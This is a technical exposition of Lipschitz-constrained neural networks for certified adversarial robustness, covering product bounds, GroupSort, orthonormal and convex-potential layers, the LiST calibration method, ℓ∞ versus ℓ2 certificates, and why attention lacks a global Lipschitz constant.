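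Penalising the product bound seemed less promising before GloRo. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) trained MNIST networks with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the product of the two weight norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified radii. A stronger one reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the radii, even on the training images, so the networks were failing to fit the data rather than failing to generalise. Adding layers helped little.

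They traced part of the problem to the functions that a ReLU network can represent when its product bound is small. Their proof, for ℓ∞ perturbations, follows the slope of a function along a line. They define the function's intrinsic variability as the sum of all its changes in slope from left to right, plus the absolute values of its slopes at the two ends.

A straight line with slope 1 never changes slope, so its total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. For |x|, the slope changes from −1 to 1, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Applying a ReLU never raises the total. A weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their totals, so a weight matrix multiplies the largest total by at most its ℓ∞ norm. A network with product bound k therefore has a total of at most 2k. Since |x| has a total of 4, any network that computes it has a product bound of at least 2, whatever its depth or weights.

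More turns make the problem worse. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine turns still has L = 1, but its total is 9 × 2 + 1 + 1 = 20, so every ReLU network that computes it has a product bound of at least 10. A limit of 1 on the product bound would rule out this function, even though the function satisfies the limit on L.

The FGL constant is 1 for |x|, which avoids the problem there, but it helps much less with the zigzag. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can change the slope by at most the size of its contribution. Nine turns of size 2 therefore require contributions whose sizes add up to at least 18. Either the positive or the negative contributions must account for at least 9 of that total, and switching on only those units gives an FGL constant of at least 9.

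Huster and colleagues still found that the FGL constant was the better training target. They penalised the bound that Raghunathan and colleagues compute for networks with one hidden layer, and obtained better certificates on MNIST than with the product bound. The function their network learned had more intrinsic variability than any network with the same product bound could have.

They also claimed that their limit extends to ℓ2 changes, arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This inequality is false for a column of two ones, which has spectral norm √2 and ℓ∞ norm 1. A separate theorem covers the ℓ2 case.

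### Why sorting works better than ReLU

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, consider networks in which every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and every activation function acts on one value at a time, never decreases and never magnifies a change. They prove that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The function |x| is not linear but has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so no such network can compute it.

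The reason is that each layer can preserve or reduce the gradient's length but cannot increase it. A ReLU that is off blocks the gradient that would pass through it. To keep the full length everywhere, every ReLU that affects the output would have to be on for every input, which would make the network linear.

Giving both weight matrices a norm of 1 halves the output of the usual two-unit network for |x|. The hidden weights become 1/√2 and −1/√2, and both output weights become 1/√2. Only one unit is on at a time, so the network computes |x|/2.

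Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, called MaxMin, the pair (a, b) becomes (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges the values, so none of the gradient disappears. With the same hidden weights, MaxMin turns x/√2 and −x/√2 into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give

|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|,

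and both weight matrices still have a norm of 1. The product bound is therefore exact.

They also prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 under different limits on the weights. The first matrix may change the value entering each hidden unit by at most 1 when the input changes by 1, and every later matrix must have an ℓ∞ norm of 1. The theorem does not cover limits on spectral norms. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) gives a related result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. One family of these networks needs a hidden width of only d + 3 for d inputs (787 for an MNIST image), though the number of layers may have to grow.

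### Building layers with a constant of 1

A penalty encourages a low bound, but layers can also be designed to guarantee one. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and multiplying its output by K allows a constant of up to K.

The simplest method, spectral normalisation, divides each matrix by its spectral norm. If a matrix stretches two directions by 2 and 0.5, the normalised matrix stretches them by 1 and 0.25. Each such layer shrinks a change in the second direction to a quarter of its size, so the network may be much less sensitive than the limit allows.

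An orthonormal matrix avoids this loss by having all its singular values equal to 1. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network with spectral norms of at most 1 has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, each of its matrices can be replaced with an orthonormal one without changing the function. They construct these matrices with Björck's algorithm, which in its simplest form repeats

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ(I + ½(I − AₖᵀAₖ)).

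A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step, 0.995 after two, and 0.99997 after three. They ran two or three steps for each training batch and 15 or more at the end. The resulting matrix is only approximately orthonormal, so a strict certificate has to account for the remaining error.

Luo and colleagues also describe the Cayley transform, which gives a matrix that is orthogonal up to rounding error. It takes any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹. Training can adjust B freely within that constraint. The transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, meaning one that reverses some direction.

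ReLU can also work if the layer has a different structure. The convex potential layer (CPL), by Meunier and co-workers, computes

h − (2/‖W‖²) W ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The ReLU slopes lie between 0 and 1, so the second term has slopes between 0 and 2 in every direction. Subtracting it from h leaves slopes between −1 and 1, so the layer's constant is at most 1. For a single input with W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes h − 2·ReLU(h), which is −|h|. The earlier impossibility results don't apply, because this guarantee uses the fact that ReLU slopes are never negative.

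Wang and Manchester's Sandwich layer uses the same fact. Its formula produces only weights that satisfy LipSDP's conditions, so training doesn't require solving an SDP.

### Penalised product bounds against built-in limits

Kuang and colleagues compared penalties with built-in limits on the same task. Their quadrature network replaces each hidden value x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes of this pair are −sin x and cos x, whose squares add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of every small change. Each unit also has a trainable scale λ and computes λ cos(x/λ) and λ sin(x/λ), which changes the function without changing the bound.

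The training method minimises the loss plus μ times the product bound. It regularly multiplies μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, so μ doubles if the bound is 20 and the target is 10, and decreases if the bound falls below the target.

They trained MNIST classifiers at ten target bounds from 10 to 100. The quadrature network had the lowest training loss at the seven largest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three smallest. The table shows five of the ten targets. Both columns on the right use the penalty.

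| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Quadrature with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.66 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

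The choice of activation mattered most when the limit was strict. At a target of 10, the ReLU network's loss was six times that of the quadrature network. At 100, it was less than twice as large, and the ReLU network, trained with a penalty on the simplest bound, did better than the more complicated Sandwich and CPL methods.

These differences had little effect on predictions. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, and halving a loss of 10⁻⁸ hardly matters. Kuang and colleagues did not report certified accuracy, so their results show that a network can fit the training data under a low bound, but not that it has larger certified radii. They also left MaxMin out of this comparison because it took too long to run.

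The advantage was clearer for autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. With the constant limited to 1 in a norm that each network learned, the quadrature network's reconstruction error on the training images was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. When each image was compressed to 32 numbers, the error (in thousandths of a squared pixel value) was 13.28 for the quadrature network, 17.24 for both principal component analysis and MaxMin, and 19.09 for the penalised ReLU network.

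### Letting training choose the constant

These methods all need a target constant, and a poor choice reduces either accuracy or robustness. LiST, the 2026 method by Chiron and colleagues, uses calibration to set this target. Béthune and colleagues had shown that the temperature of the loss controls the balance between accuracy and margin. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ has the same effect as dividing the constant L by τ, so LiST drops the temperature and adjusts L instead.

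After each pass through the training data, it does the following:

1. Take a tenth of the training set, which the network has not trained on, and find the temperature T that best matches the predicted probabilities to the actual accuracy. A value above 1 means that the network is overconfident.
2. Divide the allowed constant by T. With L = 20 and T = 1.25, the new limit is 16.
3. Continue until L has stopped changing, then fix it and train on all the data.

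On CIFAR-10, the limit settled at about 34.7. Starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other, but the result depends on the network, the data and the training settings. An offset ξ in the loss trains the network toward wider margins. The table compares LiST with networks that have a fixed constant. The certified radius is 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm, while AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, can change the input by up to 0.5 in the same norm.

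| Limit on the constant | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.14% | 55.89% | 47.45% |
| 4 | 78.17% | 62.12% | 51.80% |
| 16 | 85.49% | 47.20% | 46.14% |
| 32 | 86.73% | 30.83% | 41.93% |
| 128 | 88.55% | 0.77% | 32.76% |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.59% | 34.52% | 43.29% |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.93% | 63.06% | 53.04% |

The strictest limit, a constant of 1, gave neither the best accuracy nor the best robustness. The network misclassified so many images that it had fewer correct predictions to certify than at a constant of 4.

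The network with a limit of 128 shows how conservative a certificate can be. Almost none of its predictions were certified at radius 0.14, but about a third withstood attacks more than three times that size. A better attack might succeed on some of those images, but it is unlikely to succeed on nearly all of them.

The certified accuracy of LiST with ξ = 0 is uncertain. It is 34.52% in the main comparison, averaged over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.76 points, but 25.78% in a test of different training-set sizes, for what appears to be the same setting. Chiron and colleagues do not explain the difference.

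The 63.06% from 2026 is 4.7 points above GloRo's 58.4% from 2021 at the same radius, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. Chiron and colleagues wanted a network that was accurate, robust and well calibrated at once, and did not present their result as a record. On Tiny-ImageNet, LiST without an offset certified 12.92% of the images and classified 42.76% correctly, while GloRo certified 22.4% and classified 35.5% correctly. Neither group tested its method on full ImageNet, so these figures don't show how well global bounds work on large photographs.

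### Why ℓ∞ guarantees are weaker

Networks trained with global bounds have mostly been certified against ℓ2 changes. Huster and colleagues found that an ℓ∞ penalty on the product bound was hard to optimise in deeper networks. Leino and colleagues also found the product bound too loose for ℓ∞ changes, and noted that other certification methods already work well for that norm.

One reason is that few matrices preserve ℓ∞ length. Many orthonormal matrices mix all their inputs and have a spectral norm of 1. A 4 by 4 orthonormal matrix whose entries are all ½ or −½ is an example, but its ℓ∞ norm is 2, because the absolute values in each row add up to 2. Ten such layers have an ℓ2 product bound of 1 and an ℓ∞ product bound of 1,024. The only square matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ length of every vector are those that just reorder the coordinates and flip signs. They cannot combine one pixel with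 another, so a useful layer with an ℓ∞ norm of 1 has to shrink some changes to its input.

Sorting still helps, because it preserves ℓ∞ length too. For |x|, hidden weights of 1 and −1, a MaxMin pair, and output weights of ½ and −½ give an ℓ∞ product bound of 1. Anil and colleagues trained networks of this type with a limit on each matrix's ℓ∞ norm. However, the certificate printed in their paper allows radii that are too large. It requires the margin to exceed Kε/2, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the score vector, but an input change of size ε can move two scores in opposite directions and close a margin of 2Kε. For example, if the scores are x and −x, K is 1 and the margin at x = 0.5 is 1. The printed rule certifies every radius below 2, although a change of 0.5 produces a tie.

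An ℓ2 certificate is also a poor substitute for an ℓ∞ one on images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 8 × √3,072, or about 443 brightness levels, to cover an ℓ∞ change of eight levels, a common attack size. That is 12 times the radius of 36 levels used to test GloRo and LiST.

### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers need different treatment because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021. Attention combines information from different tokens (pieces of text or image patches, represented as vectors). For each token, it takes the inner product of that token's query vector with every token's key vector. The softmax function turns these inner products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

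Three tokens with one number each are enough to show why. Let their values be x, a and −a, and use each number as its own query, key and value. The weights for the first token are proportional to e^(x²), e^(xa) and e^(−xa). At x = 0, all three weights are ⅓ and the output is 0. If x rises slightly, the weights shift towards a and away from −a, and the slope of the output is

(2a² + 1)/3.

This slope is 1 when a is 1, 67 when a is 10 and 6,667 when a is 100. No finite constant bounds the slope for every value of a.

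Attention's slope grows because attention multiplies inputs by other inputs, first in the inner products and then in the weighted average. Softmax does not cause this growth, since its ℓ2 constant is ½, as Luo and colleagues calculate. In the networks covered by the FGL constant, the input affects the gradient only through slopes in a known interval, such as [0, 1]. Attention's gradient also includes the tokens, so no fixed interval contains every factor.

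Limiting the inputs to attention makes its Lipschitz constant finite. If every token in the example must lie between −10 and 10, the slope at x = 0 is at most 67. A network can enforce such a limit by moving any token outside a ball to the nearest point of the ball, which never increases the distance between two tokens. Attention then has a finite constant over all inputs, but the bound on that constant grows roughly with the square of the ball's radius.

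Layer normalisation, which most transformers already use, also limits the size of tokens, but it can introduce steep slopes. A simplified, one-number version computes x/√(x² + c), where c is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Its slope at zero is 1/√c, which is about 316 for the common choice c = 0.00001. If c were 0, the function would have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Kim and co-authors instead changed the attention weights, replacing the inner product of the query and key with minus their squared distance and using the same matrix to compute the query and key. A distant token then receives so little weight that its large value has little effect. In the three-token example, the slope at x = 0 becomes 1.42 for a = 1 and almost exactly 1 for a = 10, and it stays below 1.7 for every a.

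A finite bound can still be too large to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the norms of the weights throughout training. A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound of 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. A 145-million-parameter model with a low bound, trained on web text, reached 21%. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model of that size required a bound above 10²⁶⁰, so a margin of 1 would certify a radius below 10⁻²⁶⁰.
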